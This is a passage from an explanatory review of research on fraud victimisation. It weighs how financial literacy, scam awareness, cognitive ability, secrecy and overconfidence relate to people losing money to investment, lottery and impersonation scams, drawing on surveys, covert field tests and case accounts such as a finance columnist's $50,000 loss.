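| High financial literacy | Less likely to lose money | Less likely to lose money | No clear link |
| Had heard of the scam | Less likely to respond or lose money | Less likely to respond or lose money | Less likely to respond |
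| Fraudster seemed "official" | More likely to lose money | More likely to lose money | More likely to lose money |
| Lonely | More likely to respond | More likely to respond and lose money | More likely to lose money |

The entry for literacy in threat scams is uncertain. *Does One Size Fit All* reports in its results and summary table that literacy protected people from these scams, but its discussion says that literacy protected them only in opportunity scams. The discussion's claim makes more intuitive sense, since financial concepts don't help a person tell whether a caller is genuine. The study also examined phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted organisation to obtain personal information. People who had attended college were less likely to respond to phishing. Only six people had lost money to it, too few to analyse.

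In opportunity scams, then, people with some college education lost money more often, while people with higher financial literacy lost it less often. This isn't a contradiction. When researchers put both factors into one statistical model, the estimate for literacy compares people with the same education, and the estimate for education compares people with the same quiz score. An invented example shows how the two can diverge:

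| Invented figures | Loss rate with low literacy | Loss rate with high literacy | Share with high literacy | Loss rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 30% | 20% | 40% | 26% |
| College | 45% | 30% | 70% | 34.5% |

High financial literacy lowers the risk of losing money by a third in both groups, and it is more common in the college group. But the college group loses money more often overall, because something else about its members raises their risk by half.

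That something could be money, or it could be the kind of offer, since opportunity scams range from lottery prizes to investments. In the NASD survey, victims of lottery and investment fraud had very different levels of education. If graduates mostly received investment offers, with larger sums and more persuasive sellers, their higher losses would be due to the type of fraud rather than their judgement.

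People who couldn't have come up with $2,000 within 30 days were also more likely to lose money in opportunity scams. Someone with a good salary and no savings might be able to pay and have a strong reason to want the offer to be real.

The Scam Tracker data probably make financial knowledge look more protective than it is. Someone who has lost $650 has a reason to report it, whatever they know about finance. But people who ignored a suspicious email will report it only if they recognised it as a scam and cared enough to visit the site, so the data leave out those who deleted it without a thought. The people in the sample who lost nothing are therefore likely to be unusually alert and well informed.

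### Knowing about fraud itself

That bias matters most for scam awareness, which had the strongest association with safety in the Scam Tracker data. DeLiema and colleagues reported that having already heard of the particular scam reduced vulnerability by up to 86%. According to the FINRA Foundation, however, only a third of the people who didn't engage already knew about that type of scam, so most of them must have stayed safe for other reasons.

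A Dutch survey avoids the problem of relying on people who file reports. Researchers at the University of Twente asked a representative sample of 2,864 people about their experiences of twelve categories of fraud in 2020, according to the university's *One in six Dutch citizens falls victim to fraudsters*. The sample came from a standing panel that had already collected extensive background information about its members. Koning's thesis, *Fraud studies into victimization and prevention*, reports that 16% of the population aged 16 and over experienced fraud that year, with losses of €2.75 billion.

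Koning, Junger and Veldkamp (2023), in *Risk factors for fraud victimization*, used these data to study exposure to fraud attempts separately from susceptibility to them. They found no clear profile of the people most at risk, apart from low self-control, a non-Western immigrant background and frequent internet use. Knowledge of fraud made people less susceptible to an attempt once it reached them, which lowered the chance of engagement or loss. This is what one would expect if awareness protects people, since knowing how a scam works doesn't stop a fraudster from sending a message.

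For *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023), the team also read the accounts of 958 near victims, people who had encountered a fraud but hadn't fallen for it. Of these, 69% mentioned knowledge of fraud as the way they had detected it. This is twice the share of non-engagers in the Scam Tracker survey who already knew about the scam, perhaps because the Dutch category was broader than knowledge of one particular scheme. People's explanations of their own good decisions aren't very reliable. Someone who hung up out of impatience, for example, may later remember recognising the trick. The estimate of susceptibility is better evidence because it compares near victims with people who lost money.

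Scam awareness therefore has a more consistent record in these surveys than financial literacy, and it applies to more kinds of fraud. But surveys can't show whether teaching people about scams would produce the same benefit, because people who follow news about fraud may already be more cautious.

### What fraud changes in its victims

Most of these surveys measured people after the fraud. Because losing money can change a person, researchers may mistake an effect of the fraud for a cause of it.

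Administrative records show how large such changes can be. *Scammed and scarred* (Rantala, Vokata and Knüpfer, 2021) followed thousands of Finns who had put money into a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with money from later ones. After the scheme collapsed, the victims earned 5% less than comparable people and had more debt and more divorces. Vihriala (2023) found that Ponzi investors' income fell by 6% on average, and that over a lifetime this loss was about twice what they had lost on the investment itself. Their earnings had begun to fall before the collapse, because people who believed they were getting richer worked less.

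A survey that asks victims about their income will therefore find them slightly poorer than they were before the fraud. A victim who earned $60,000 before the collapse would report about $57,000. This small bias couldn't explain why surveys find investment victims to be richer than average, and if anything the original difference was a little larger. Divorce is a more serious problem for claims that marriage protects people from fraud, because losing money can lead to divorce. In *Does One Size Fit All*, married people were less likely to lose money in opportunity scams. A loss of $650 would rarely end a marriage, so marriage may well protect people from scams of that size, perhaps because a spouse hears about the offer. With a ruinous investment fraud, it would be much harder to tell whether the fraud or the divorce came first.

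*The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* reports that victims also became more willing to take financial risks afterwards than similar people who weren't victims. In surveys where investment victims were keener on unregulated investments than other investors were, some of that enthusiasm may therefore have developed after they lost money, for instance because they hoped to win it back.

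A survey will underestimate how much financial knowledge protects people if victims study finance after a loss, as some in the NASD survey may have done. Declining mental ability has the opposite effect, leading surveys to overestimate the protection, because it can both lower a person's quiz score and make them easier to deceive. *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* found that declining cognition predicted later victimisation. In an older sample, some of the protection that appears to come from financial literacy might come from good memory and reasoning.

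### Swedish pension records

A stronger design measures people before the fraud and identifies victims without asking them. Sweden's public pension system made this possible. Workers choose investment funds for part of their state pension from a government-run menu, and the authorities expelled six fund companies from it for misconduct. Criminal investigations into some of these companies later led to prison sentences. In *Cognitive ability and financial fraud victimization*, Malisa, Hagen and Nystedt (2025) linked records of who had chosen the expelled companies' funds to scores from the ability tests that Swedes took at military enlistment.

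The records include savers who never realised anything was wrong and savers too embarrassed to admit it, which avoids most of the problem of under-reporting. The enlistment tests predate the frauds, so losing money couldn't have affected the scores.

Malisa and colleagues found that the higher people had scored, the less likely they were to invest with the fraudulent companies. The relationship was strong and almost linear, with no threshold above which more ability stopped helping. They also checked whether lower-scoring people simply ended up in worse funds of every kind, and concluded that this didn't explain the result.

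The tests measured cognitive ability, however, not financial literacy, and someone can reason well but know nothing about bonds. Verbal skills mattered especially, which suggests that understanding and questioning what a seller says may be more useful than doing the arithmetic. Because military service was compulsory only for men for most of the relevant decades, the results are also much more informative about men than about women.

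Financial advisers played an important part in these frauds. Malisa's doctoral thesis, *Pensions, retirement behaviour and financial fraud victimisation* (2022), which includes earlier work on the same companies, found that savers in the fraudulent funds were more likely than others to use advisers, and that some advisers had steered them into those funds. Savers who followed an adviser had to judge whether to trust that person, and may never have examined the fund. Higher-scoring savers may have been safer partly because they chose their own funds or turned away advisers who approached them.

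The thesis also found that investors in the fraudulent companies were socioeconomically similar to everyone else. This is surprising because people with higher cognitive ability earn more on average, so a strong link between ability and investing in these companies should normally produce a difference in income. Advisers may have tried harder to recruit people with larger pensions, which would have offset that difference. Malisa nevertheless told Jönköping International Business School, in *Focus on Pensions and retirement behavior in a new doctoral dissertation*, that people of low intelligence suffered most and that the frauds would widen economic gaps in retirement.

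Savers can end up in a fraudulent fund without choosing it. In June 2016 the Swedish Pensions Agency removed Falcon Funds, a Maltese fund, from the pension system after finding mis-selling and fraudulent transfers of savers' money, according to MaltaToday's *Court battle for lost pension savings*. The man whom investigators identified as the organiser had merged another fund's client records into Falcon, which brought in millions almost immediately. Financial knowledge could not have protected savers who were moved without their permission. If many savers entered the fund this way, records of who held it probably understate how much ability protected those who did have a choice.

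Other cases were harder to recognise as fraud. *Det Allra bästa premiepensionssystemet* (Jansson, 2019) describes how the owners of Allra, another of the expelled companies, benefited at the savers' expense while the funds charged high fees and grew only moderately. A careful saver could have avoided Allra because of its fees without suspecting any crime.

In a thesis, Malisa found that savers with higher scores were more likely than others to leave the fraudulent companies after the fraud became public, but no more likely to leave before then. Their ability seems to have helped them avoid these funds and act on the news, but there is no sign that it helped those who had already invested discover what the managers were hiding.

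## Who responds to prize offers and impersonation calls

The Swedish pension records identify victims without asking them, but they don't show how anyone responded to a seller. Some researchers have observed this directly by posing as fraudsters. They know whom they approached and what each person did, so their results don't depend on victims' memories or willingness to admit a mistake.

### A fake government agency

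*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago ran with the FINRA Foundation in late 2021. The 644 participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing and were not told about the test beforehand. Their average age was almost 86, more than three quarters were women, and they had an average of 16 years of education, about as much as a US college graduate.

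The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" that supposedly kept files on people's Social Security and Medicare benefits. In October and November they sent everyone two letters warning of a possible breach and asking them to confirm their account details through a toll-free number or a website. They also emailed this message to the 223 people whose email addresses they had. Finally, a live agent tried to call each person twice, said there was suspicious activity on the account, and asked whether a requested change was genuine.

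186 people answered one of the agent's calls and 17 called the number in the letter. The researchers classed 97 of them as skeptical, meaning that they questioned the call or refused to cooperate, and gave no information. They classed the other 106 as going along with the call, meaning that they raised no doubts, confirmed that they hadn't changed their details, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Another 441 people neither answered nor called.

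The 106 are 16.4% of the 644 people whom the researchers tried to reach, but 52.2% of the 203 who spoke to the agent. The lower figure is the product of two chances:

0.315 (speaking to the agent) × 0.522 (going along, once speaking) = 0.164

The 16.4% rate for the whole group shows how many people on a list a fraudster might persuade, but it depends on how often he calls. The 52.2% rate among those who answered is a better measure of how well people judge a caller. More calls could have persuaded about half of the whole group if the people who never answered had simply been out and would have behaved like the rest, but would have achieved little if they were deliberately ignoring unknown numbers.

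People can also go along with a call without losing anything. About a quarter of the 106 who went along gave no personal information. Those who did give some make up 12% of all participants, or nearly 40% of those who spoke to the agent. Close to 5% of all participants gave the Social Security digits. Yu and colleagues say their results far exceed the fraud rates found in surveys, which suggest that about one in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment becomes a victim each year. But those surveys count people who say they were defrauded, and some of the 106 might have become suspicious before losing any money.

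### Who was skeptical and who went along

| | Didn't answer or ring (441) | Skeptical (97) | Went along (106) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial literacy score, out of 100 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 | .01 |
| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 | .27 |
| Scam awareness (1 = most aware, 7 = least) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 | <.001 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% | .02 |
| Said they had been a fraud victim | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% | .30 |

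The skeptical group scored 7.2 points higher on financial literacy than the people who went along (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 13.3). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 63% of people who score 60 would go along once they are on the phone, compared with about 43% of people who score 90. That is a useful reduction, but many financially literate people would still tell a stranger about their benefits.

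Education made no clear difference. The people who went along had slightly more schooling than the skeptics, and the estimates are precise enough that a substantial advantage for the skeptics is unlikely. Loneliness and trust in other people didn't distinguish the groups either, although in the Scam Tracker survey lonely people were more likely to respond to scams.

People who went along with the call were less aware of scams than the skeptics and the people who never answered. Relative to the spread of scores, the gap between them and the skeptics was about as large for awareness as for financial literacy. The people who never answered were at least as aware as the skeptics. Knowing about telephone fraud may have protected some of them by leading them not to pick up.

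Because dementia could explain part of this pattern, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison without the 82 participants who had it. The people who went along were still the least aware of scams. The skeptics still had the highest average financial literacy, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only 19 of the excluded people had spoken to the agent, so the smaller sample probably doesn't fully explain this change, and the gap itself may have narrowed. Most of those who went along did not have dementia. Of the 184 people without dementia who spoke to the agent, 91 went along, still about half.

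The rate in ordinary life could be lower than half, because people who agree to have researchers examine them every year may be unusually cooperative and are used to answering personal questions. It could also be higher, because the agent used none of the pressure that real fraudsters apply, and the agency didn't exist, so anyone who looked it up should have found nothing official.

A different team tested email in the same covert way. They told adults in Florida that a study was about how well people "understand themselves and others", then sent them simulated phishing messages. Their paper, *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, links greater vulnerability to older age, lower cognition and a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. Both tests suggest that mental decline increases vulnerability, but the Chicago figures show that people without dementia are also at considerable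 risk.

### Mock prize letters

A call about a breached account makes people afraid of losing something, whereas a prize offer appeals to hope and gives them time to decide. In *Call to Claim your Prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied the first step of a lottery scam, when a person decides whether to contact the sender. They modelled a letter on 25 real ones that had drawn in victims around Los Angeles, and showed it to Americans recruited online for 50 cents each. Unlike the people in Chicago, these participants knew they were in a study and only had to say how likely they would be to call.

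In the first experiment, 48.8% of 211 people said they were at least somewhat likely to call the "activation number" in the letter. Wood and colleagues had predicted 5% to 10%. In the same sample, 61% wrote that the letter might be a scam. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least about a tenth of the sample must have suspected a scam and still considered calling.

The team also varied the letter. Some versions named Target, Costco and Walmart as the source of the person's details, while others mentioned only a "vendor". Some gave a deadline, and others just urged the reader to reply soon. These changes made no overall difference, although fraudsters often use both tactics. Wood and colleagues suspect their versions were too mild. They also cite an earlier field test in which Peter Fischer and colleagues mailed letters to people's homes. Neither the size of the reward nor signs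 of authority reliably changed how many people replied.

People's willingness to call was much more closely related to their judgements of the offer than to their education. Differences in how beneficial they thought the offer was accounted for 41% of the variation in willingness, and differences in how risky they thought it was accounted for 28%, though these shares overlap. Education accounted for about 3%, with better-educated people less willing to call. But participants rated the benefits and risks after saying whether they would call, so the ratings could partly be a result of the decision. Someone who had just expressed interest might have rated the offer more favourably to be consistent.

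In the second experiment, Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 291 people to a letter offering a $50,000 prize with no fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. Average willingness to respond, on a seven-point scale, was 3.19 without a fee, 2.48 with the $5 fee and 2.39 with the $100 fee. Charging $5 lowered willingness, but raising the fee to $100 made little further difference. Across all three groups, 25.7% were at least somewhat likely to respond. That figure includes people whose letter mentioned no fee, so it isn't the share who would have paid.

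Random assignment makes the evidence for the fee's effect fairly convincing. The overall level of interest is less reliable, because participants risked nothing by saying they were "likely" to respond to a hypothetical letter, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the offer may have seemed more trustworthy because it was part of a university project.

Numeracy (skill with numbers) didn't predict willingness in either experiment. This is weak evidence against the value of knowledge, because Wood and colleagues asked people to rate their own numeracy instead of testing it. Rejecting the letter also took no arithmetic, only knowing that real prizes are free or that a call would be the first of several requests. Wood and colleagues think many participants understood that the letter might be a scam but saw little harm in calling because they didn't know how such scams proceed. Some people don't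 learn this even after losing money. In the Scam Tracker survey, DeLiema and colleagues found that people who had lost money in earlier scams were more likely to respond to another offer of a prize, job or investment.

Less educated people were again more willing to respond in the second experiment, which fits the 2006 NASD survey, where lottery fraud victims tended to have little education. Wood and colleagues suggest that education may be linked to patience, so that less educated people find a large prize harder to resist. They also suggest better-educated people are more likely to fall for investment scams, and less educated people for sweepstakes scams.

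### Checking who is calling

Financial knowledge has even less to do with "It's me" fraud (*ore ore sagi*), a Japanese scam in which the caller pretends to be the target's child or grandchild. He might say that he has lost a bag with a cheque in it and needs money at once. People do lose bags and parents do lend their children money, so the request may be financially plausible even though the caller's identity is false. A retired banker can detect the impersonation only as anyone else would, by noticing something wrong with the voice or by ringing the relative on their usual number.

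In one type of impersonation call common in Hong Kong, the caller gets the target to guess who is calling, then poses as that person. One older man interviewed for *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* described a caller who kept saying "uncle, uncle" and wouldn't give a name, hoping that he would suggest one. Another interviewee said that real friends seldom ask people to guess who they are. When a caller announced a prize and asked for a name and identity card number, a third replied that the caller would already have the name if the draw were real. People could reason this way without financial knowledge, such as an understanding of compound interest.

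If financial literacy helps mainly when the lie is about money, it should protect people from some impersonation scams more than others. *Who Is Next?* (Kadoya, Khan and colleagues, 2021) partly tests this with an online survey of 11,218 Japanese adults. The survey covered three types of fraud, but not "It's me" fraud. In billing fraud, the fraudster demands payment for something the target never bought. In loan guarantee fraud, he promises a loan in return for an advance fee. In refund fraud, he poses as an official offering a refund, then talks the target through steps at a cash machine that actually send the target's money to him.

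People who answered all three financial literacy questions correctly had about 36% lower odds of reporting billing fraud and 46% lower odds of reporting loan guarantee fraud than people who answered none correctly. Kadoya and colleagues found no link for refund fraud, where the story depends most heavily on the caller's claim to be an official. This is the expected pattern, but the evidence for it is weak, because fewer than 1% of respondents reported refund fraud and the margin of error is wide enough that literacy could have halved the odds or doubled them. Kadoya and colleagues also counted people as victims if they encountered a fraud but lost nothing, so the count includes some people who saw through the caller.

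A smaller study, *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022), compared 56 confirmed victims aged 60 and over, who had reported the fraud to the police in Kyoto Prefecture, with 99 people of similar age who had never been victims. Most of the victims had dealt with impostors. In 33 cases, the fraudster had posed as someone like a police officer or bank employee and asked for the victim's bank card and PIN. Only two cases were "It's me" fraud. Three quarters of the frauds began with a telephone call.

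The victims averaged about 12 years of education, compared with 13 for the non-victims. More of them were women (87.5%, compared with 61.6%), and fewer went out every day (46%, compared with 74%). They also agreed more strongly that they picked up the phone as soon as it rang. These habits suggest the victims were easier to contact. They were no more interested in tempting offers than the non-victims, and no more likely to say that a forceful stranger frightened them.

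The victims also remembered having been more confident that nobody could scam them, rating their earlier confidence at 2.20 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.37 for the non-victims. Someone who has just lost money might exaggerate how sure they used to be, but the victims' confidence at the time of the survey, which doesn't depend on memory, was still 1.82. Confidence isn't a reliable sign of who will fall for a call, though. In a Japanese police survey, 95.2% of people who lost money to an "It's me" fraud had thought they would never be victims, but so had 85.1% of those who escaped one.

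The two Japanese studies conflict on whether living with other people protects against fraud. Ueno and colleagues found that victims more often lived alone, but in Kadoya and colleagues' survey, people who lived with family had roughly twice the odds of reporting a fraud. This may be because the studies define a victim differently. Relatives might help someone recognise an attempt, and that person would count as a victim in the survey but not appear in the police files. The samples also differ considerably in age, since the average respondent in the larger survey was 48.

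### A finance columnist who handed over $50,000

*The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box* (Cowles, 2024) describes how a well-informed person can fail to check who is calling. Charlotte Cowles had written *New York* magazine's personal finance column for seven years and had also written a weekly column for the business section of the *New York Times*. Her essay attracted attention because she was such an unlikely victim, so it cannot show how often such people are deceived. It is useful because she recorded what she checked and what the callers told her.

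On Halloween in 2023, a woman who said she worked for Amazon told Cowles that someone had bought $8,000 of computers through a business account in her name. The woman transferred her to an "investigator" at the Federal Trade Commission, who gave a badge number. According to Deseret News, he said she had 22 bank accounts registered to her and warrants for her arrest in two states. He then passed her to a supposed CIA agent. Cowles says the man on the phone knew her address, her Social Security number and her family's names, and forbade her to tell her husband, the police or a lawyer. That evening she put $50,000 in a shoe box and passed it through the window of a white Mercedes.

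She had checked her Amazon account for the purchases and found none, and she saw nothing unusual in her bank accounts. UnHerd (2024) quotes her as saying she also searched online for her name with "warrant" and "money laundering" and found nothing. But the callers had claimed that criminals were using other accounts in her name, so finding nothing in her own accounts didn't contradict them. None of these checks could show whether the man worked for the FTC, and she had no independent way to verify his badge number during the call. His knowledge of her family showed only that he had obtained her personal data. The police later told her that such details are available online.

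She could have tested the claim that mattered by calling the FTC on a number she had found herself. In its consumer advice, the FTC warns that impostors supply fake badge numbers and ID cards, and that it has no "agents". Military Consumer, a US government website, advises people not to trust caller ID or call back a number that a caller has left, and adds that nobody legitimate will insist on secrecy.

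Cowles knew a rule that should have protected her, that government agencies don't ask for money, but she told Mamamia's *I'm a finance journalist who wrote about con artists* that "under this particular circumstance, it felt different". For hours the callers hadn't asked for any. They said the authorities were about to freeze her accounts, and asked how much her family would need to live on for a year. The $50,000 was her own estimate. The callers said they would keep the cash safe and give her a government cheque in exchange, so she had no investment to assess and no promised profit to make her suspicious.

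Cowles had been texting her husband during the call until the fake investigator said that continuing would implicate him. Paskalides (2024), in *How A Personal Finance Expert Fell For A Financial Scam*, quotes her as saying that most people who escape do so because someone interrupts them, not because they are smarter or better at spotting warning signs. That is her impression, and most of the Dutch near victims credited their knowledge of fraud instead, but it would explain why the callers worked so hard to keep her on the phone and away from everyone she knew.

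## How knowledge can make a person easier to deceive

Cowles's knowledge of personal finance didn't protect her. Some researchers go further and claim that knowledge can help the fraudster. If they are right, people who know more should be more likely to respond when a fraudster contacts them, or to pay once they have responded.

Many of these mechanisms were first proposed to explain why investment fraud victims scored higher than other people on financial literacy in the 2006 NASD survey. Some would explain only why knowledge fails to help, not why the victims scored higher.

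### The NASD team's three explanations

The Consumer Fraud Research Group, which ran that survey, offered three possible explanations and said that only more research could settle the matter. One was a "knowing-doing gap", a phrase from the Stanford business professor Jeffrey Pfeffer. Victims may know enough to avoid fraud but fail to use that knowledge. If so, they should be able to state the rule that would have saved them.

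Some scammers can answer objections that draw on what the victim knows. Cowles knew that government agencies don't ask for money. The UK Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009) describes a man who was told that he had won a Spanish lottery but had to pay before he could collect. He objected that, as far as he knew, lotteries weren't taxed, and the caller replied that only residents of Spain were exempt. He paid about £780. His sons told him it was a known scam and the Spanish embassy agreed, but he made two more payments and lost over £5,000 in all.

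The gap between having knowledge and applying it is a less convincing explanation of the quiz scores. It is hard to see how knowing that bond prices fall when interest rates rise would help anyone expose a company that doesn't exist. A more useful question was whether any agency insures people against stock market losses, and most of the victims in Shadel and Pak's survey didn't know the answer.

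Stress might stop people from using what they know, and the NASD survey offers some indirect support for this. Among investment fraud victims, 23% had recently lost a job, compared with 9% of non-victims, and 52% had suffered a serious illness or injury, compared with 36%. But respondents reported these events after the fraud. Other events that were more common among victims, such as legal problems and worsening finances, could easily have resulted from the fraud.

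The team's preferred explanation was that victims understood investments but not persuasion. If so, victims should be more receptive to a fraudulent pitch than non-victims who know as much about investing. To test this, the team drafted questions in which interviewers would read out a pitch for a company that made fuel from soya beans and promised investors 15 to 20 times their money, then ask how interested the person was. In a second version, the caller also asked for a date of birth and a Social Security number. The team cut these questions to shorten the survey, so it didn't test the explanation. Shadel and Pak's later test of how victims reacted to sales lines was inconclusive.

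The remaining explanation, the "expert snare", is the only one of the three in which knowledge does harm. According to this explanation, fraudsters praise a target's expertise, and the target then avoids asking probing questions for fear of seeming ignorant. The team had described the tactic in earlier work but didn't include it among the thirteen it counted in the recorded sales calls, so the counts don't show how often fraudsters use it. The recordings couldn't show its effect on victims either, because the people answering the phone were investigators.

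This kind of flattery might work on people who want to be seen as experts, whether or not they have any expertise. A novice who has just been told he is good at business may be more afraid of asking a foolish question than a fund manager would be.

### The Exeter study

*The psychology of scams* makes a bolder claim. Its summary states that victims often know more than average about the subject of the scam, and that such knowledge can increase the risk of becoming a victim. Psychologists at the University of Exeter carried out the research for the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer protection agency. It had four parts:

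- The researchers interviewed 30 people about scams and analysed the interviews with the 25 who had lost money.
- They used software to analyse the wording of 583 scam letters, emails and web pages.
- They compared victims with non-victims using two questionnaires, with 103 usable replies from a panel of research volunteers and 116 from households in two Somerset towns.
- They posted 10,000 mock prize letters. In half of the envelopes the reader saw an invitation to take part in research first, and in the other half the fake letter. They received 947 usable replies.

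The claim about knowledge rests mainly on the interviews and on earlier work. The researchers quote one interviewee who had dealt with brokers on the London Stock Exchange and assumed that this seller would be no different. Another had spent years in the industry that the offer concerned, and a third knew a little about American stables. But everyone whose interview they analysed had lost money, so the interviews can't show that victims knew more than non-victims or the average person. There were also counterexamples, such as an interviewee who lost about £6,000 through a fake racing tipster and claimed to know nothing about betting.

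The earlier work adds little independent support. For investment fraud, the researchers cite Shadel and Pak's thesis, which re-analysed the NASD survey. They also cite a study in which frequent internet users trusted the internet more than other people. This trust might make them easier to deceive online, but the finding is about trust, not losses.

The second questionnaire could have tested the claim, because it asked people how far they agreed that they had a lot of background knowledge of the scam's topic. The report's tables of results don't include the answers, although its conclusions list background knowledge among the influences that the questionnaires confirmed. The mock letters didn't test the claim either. The researchers varied the letters' prize size, official appearance and emotional appeal, but didn't ask recipients what they knew about prize draws.

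The interviews are more useful as illustrations of how knowledge might mislead someone. Experience with honest brokers gave one investor a reason to trust a dishonest one. Many bogus lottery letters used the names of real lotteries or well-known charities, and a person who has heard of Spain's lotteries may find a letter that names one more believable. The man who questioned the tax on his winnings knew enough to object, but he didn't know Spanish law, so he couldn't tell that the answer was false. These victims knew something about the subject but not the detail that would have exposed the lie, and knowing more would probably have helped them.

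Interest in a subject could also explain why people who know more about it are more likely to engage with a related scam, even if their knowledge does not make them easier to deceive. Racing fans tend to know about racing, and they may read a tipster's letter that other people throw away.

### Effort and selective search

In the Exeter research, victims reported putting more effort into analysing scams than non-victims did, although the researchers had expected to find that victims had thought too little about the offer. If victims put in more effort than non-victims when both were considering the same offer, that would suggest that careful analysis doesn't protect people and may even make them more likely to be deceived.

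The researchers doubted that interpretation because victims had already been drawn in, whereas many non-victims discard scams immediately. Their explanation is likely, since respondents reported in the questionnaires whether they had reacted to a scam, for example by asking for further details. The "victims" may therefore include people who engaged but never paid, and people who engage with an offer will spend longer on it than people who throw it away. To find out whether effort protects people, researchers would need to compare those who studied an offer and paid with those who studied it and refused.

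The measurements were also weak. The first questionnaire had only about 11 victims, and the difference between them and the non-victims narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). The difference was clearer in the second questionnaire, but the statements about effort had a reliability of just 0.37, on a measure that is close to 1 when people answer related questions consistently. The researchers normally required at least 0.65 but made an exception because a similar set of statements had reached 0.70 in the first questionnaire.

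Effort may do little good if people use it to look for confirmation. The Office of Fair Trading study draws on psychological research in which people who had more information favouring one option searched more selectively and made worse decisions. If the same is true of fraud, an investor who likes an offer will use his knowledge to find reasons to accept it and will give too little weight to warnings.

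The study didn't record what people looked up, so it didn't test this directly. The closest evidence comes from an interviewee whom the sellers encouraged to look for himself. He found a website that seemed genuine and matched what they had told him. The fraudsters had probably built the site, in which case it could only have confirmed their story. An experienced investor might have made the same mistake, or might have known to check the regulator's register of authorised firms, which the fraudsters didn't control. Knowledge could therefore make a person's checks either worse or better.

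### Relying on one's own judgement and keeping quiet

People who trust their own knowledge may see less need for a second opinion. The Consumer Fraud Research Group suggested that investment fraud victims' reliance on their own experience and knowledge might isolate them when they needed advice.

But lottery victims, who scored lowest on the quiz, were also more likely than non-victims to rely on their own experience. They agreed more strongly that it is best to use one's own judgement because professionals often can't be trusted. Self-reliance among victims therefore doesn't seem to depend on financial knowledge. Some victims may also have become more self-reliant after the fraud, since being deceived by a supposed professional is a good reason to stop trusting professionals.

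The investment victims didn't clearly lack advice either. The survey included eleven questions about what people did before investing, such as whether they consulted a financial planner or a stockbroker. Besides self-reliance, victims differed significantly from other people only in using more free seminars and more material from sales agents they didn't know. They seem to have taken in more outside information than other people, but it came from sellers.

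Secrecy removes the chance that a relative or friend will notice the fraud. One woman in the Exeter interviews hadn't told her husband because he would probably have called her a fool and tried to interfere. The researchers thought some victims half knew that responding was unwise and didn't want anyone to confirm it. In the second questionnaire, victims agreed more than non-victims that talking to others about the offer would have felt uncomfortable, though this result comes from a single question. Fraudsters also encourage secrecy, and in some bogus lottery letters they told winners to say nothing even to their families, supposedly to stop others from claiming the prize.

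Secrecy could explain why an expert's knowledge isn't enough, since even an expert can lack an outside view. But the study didn't compare how secretive more and less knowledgeable victims were. Telling other people doesn't always protect a victim either, as the case of the man with the Spanish lottery win showed.

### Overconfidence

The overconfidence explanation predicts that, among people who know equally little, those who think they know more will lose money more often. Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *Aging, Financial Literacy, and Fraud*, tested a version of this among older people in the Chicago area. They used data from the research centre that later invented the "US Retirement Protection Task Force". Participants answered nine questions about finance and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 (not at all confident) to 3 (extremely confident). The researchers then calculated:

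Overconfidence = sum of the confidence ratings for the wrong answers

For example, someone who gets three answers wrong and is fairly confident (2) about each scores 6. Someone who gets every answer right scores 0, however confident they are.

Of 731 people without dementia, 70 said in one of their yearly interviews that they had recently been victims of financial fraud. People whose overconfidence was one standard deviation higher had 36% higher odds of being victims. *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*, by the same team, repeated the analysis after more people had joined the study and found 26% higher odds. That increase would raise an average participant's risk from about 12% to about 14.5%.

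| Average score | Fraud victims (93) | Everyone else (694) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 9 | 6.25 | 6.36 |
| Total confidence, out of 27 | 19.53 | 18.73 |
| Overconfidence | 4.89 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in overconfidence was statistically significant. Neither low knowledge nor high confidence predicted fraud by itself. Gamble and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because people who realise they know little may be cautious, while people who know a lot have good grounds for confidence.

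This evidence concerns false beliefs that people hold confidently, and it doesn't show that knowledge makes people easier to deceive. A person who knows more has fewer wrong answers to be confident about, so knowledge tends to lower the overconfidence score. The later paper states that financial knowledge protects against fraud, but its results show no significant link between the number of correct answers and being a victim.

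The timing is also a problem, because the researchers used each person's first questionnaire to measure overconfidence, and 31 of the 93 victims had already reported a fraud by then. Their scores can't show how confident they were before the fraud.

The 2013 paper's second sign of overconfidence was holding more than a quarter of one's wealth in a single company's shares. Ten percent of victims did this, compared with 5% of the others, and the odds of fraud were about two and a half times as high for people who did. But that 10% was only seven people. Gamble and colleagues also acknowledge that bad advice could explain both the shareholdings and the fraud, since 15 of the 40 people with such holdings had help with financial decisions from outside their household.

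Knowledge could still lead to overconfidence if it fades but the confidence remains. As participants' memory and reasoning declined, they answered fewer questions about finance and arithmetic correctly and became less confident in general, but their confidence in managing their own money didn't fall. Of 146 people with a clear long-term decline, only 76 had help with financial decisions. A retired accountant might therefore keep trusting their financial judgement after it had deteriorated. The evidence is incomplete, because the researchers found no significant link between cognitive decline and a rise in the overconfidence score.

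### The "guaranteed" 25% return

*Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of 1,004 US adults, funded by the FINRA Foundation, that ran from 5 to 8 September 2025 and whose results came out in March 2026. Before mentioning fraud, pollsters first asked respondents about an investment that promised a "guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return" for five years. That return would triple an investor's money (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05), and no honest seller could promise it. Yet 21% of respondents said they would definitely invest and 42% said they probably would, a total of 63%.

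People who might be expected to know better were more likely to say they would invest. Investors said yes more often than non-investors (72% compared with 52%), and people earning over $100,000 said yes more often than those earning under $50,000 (74% compared with 58%). People aged 50 and over were a little more cautious than younger adults (59% compared with 67%).

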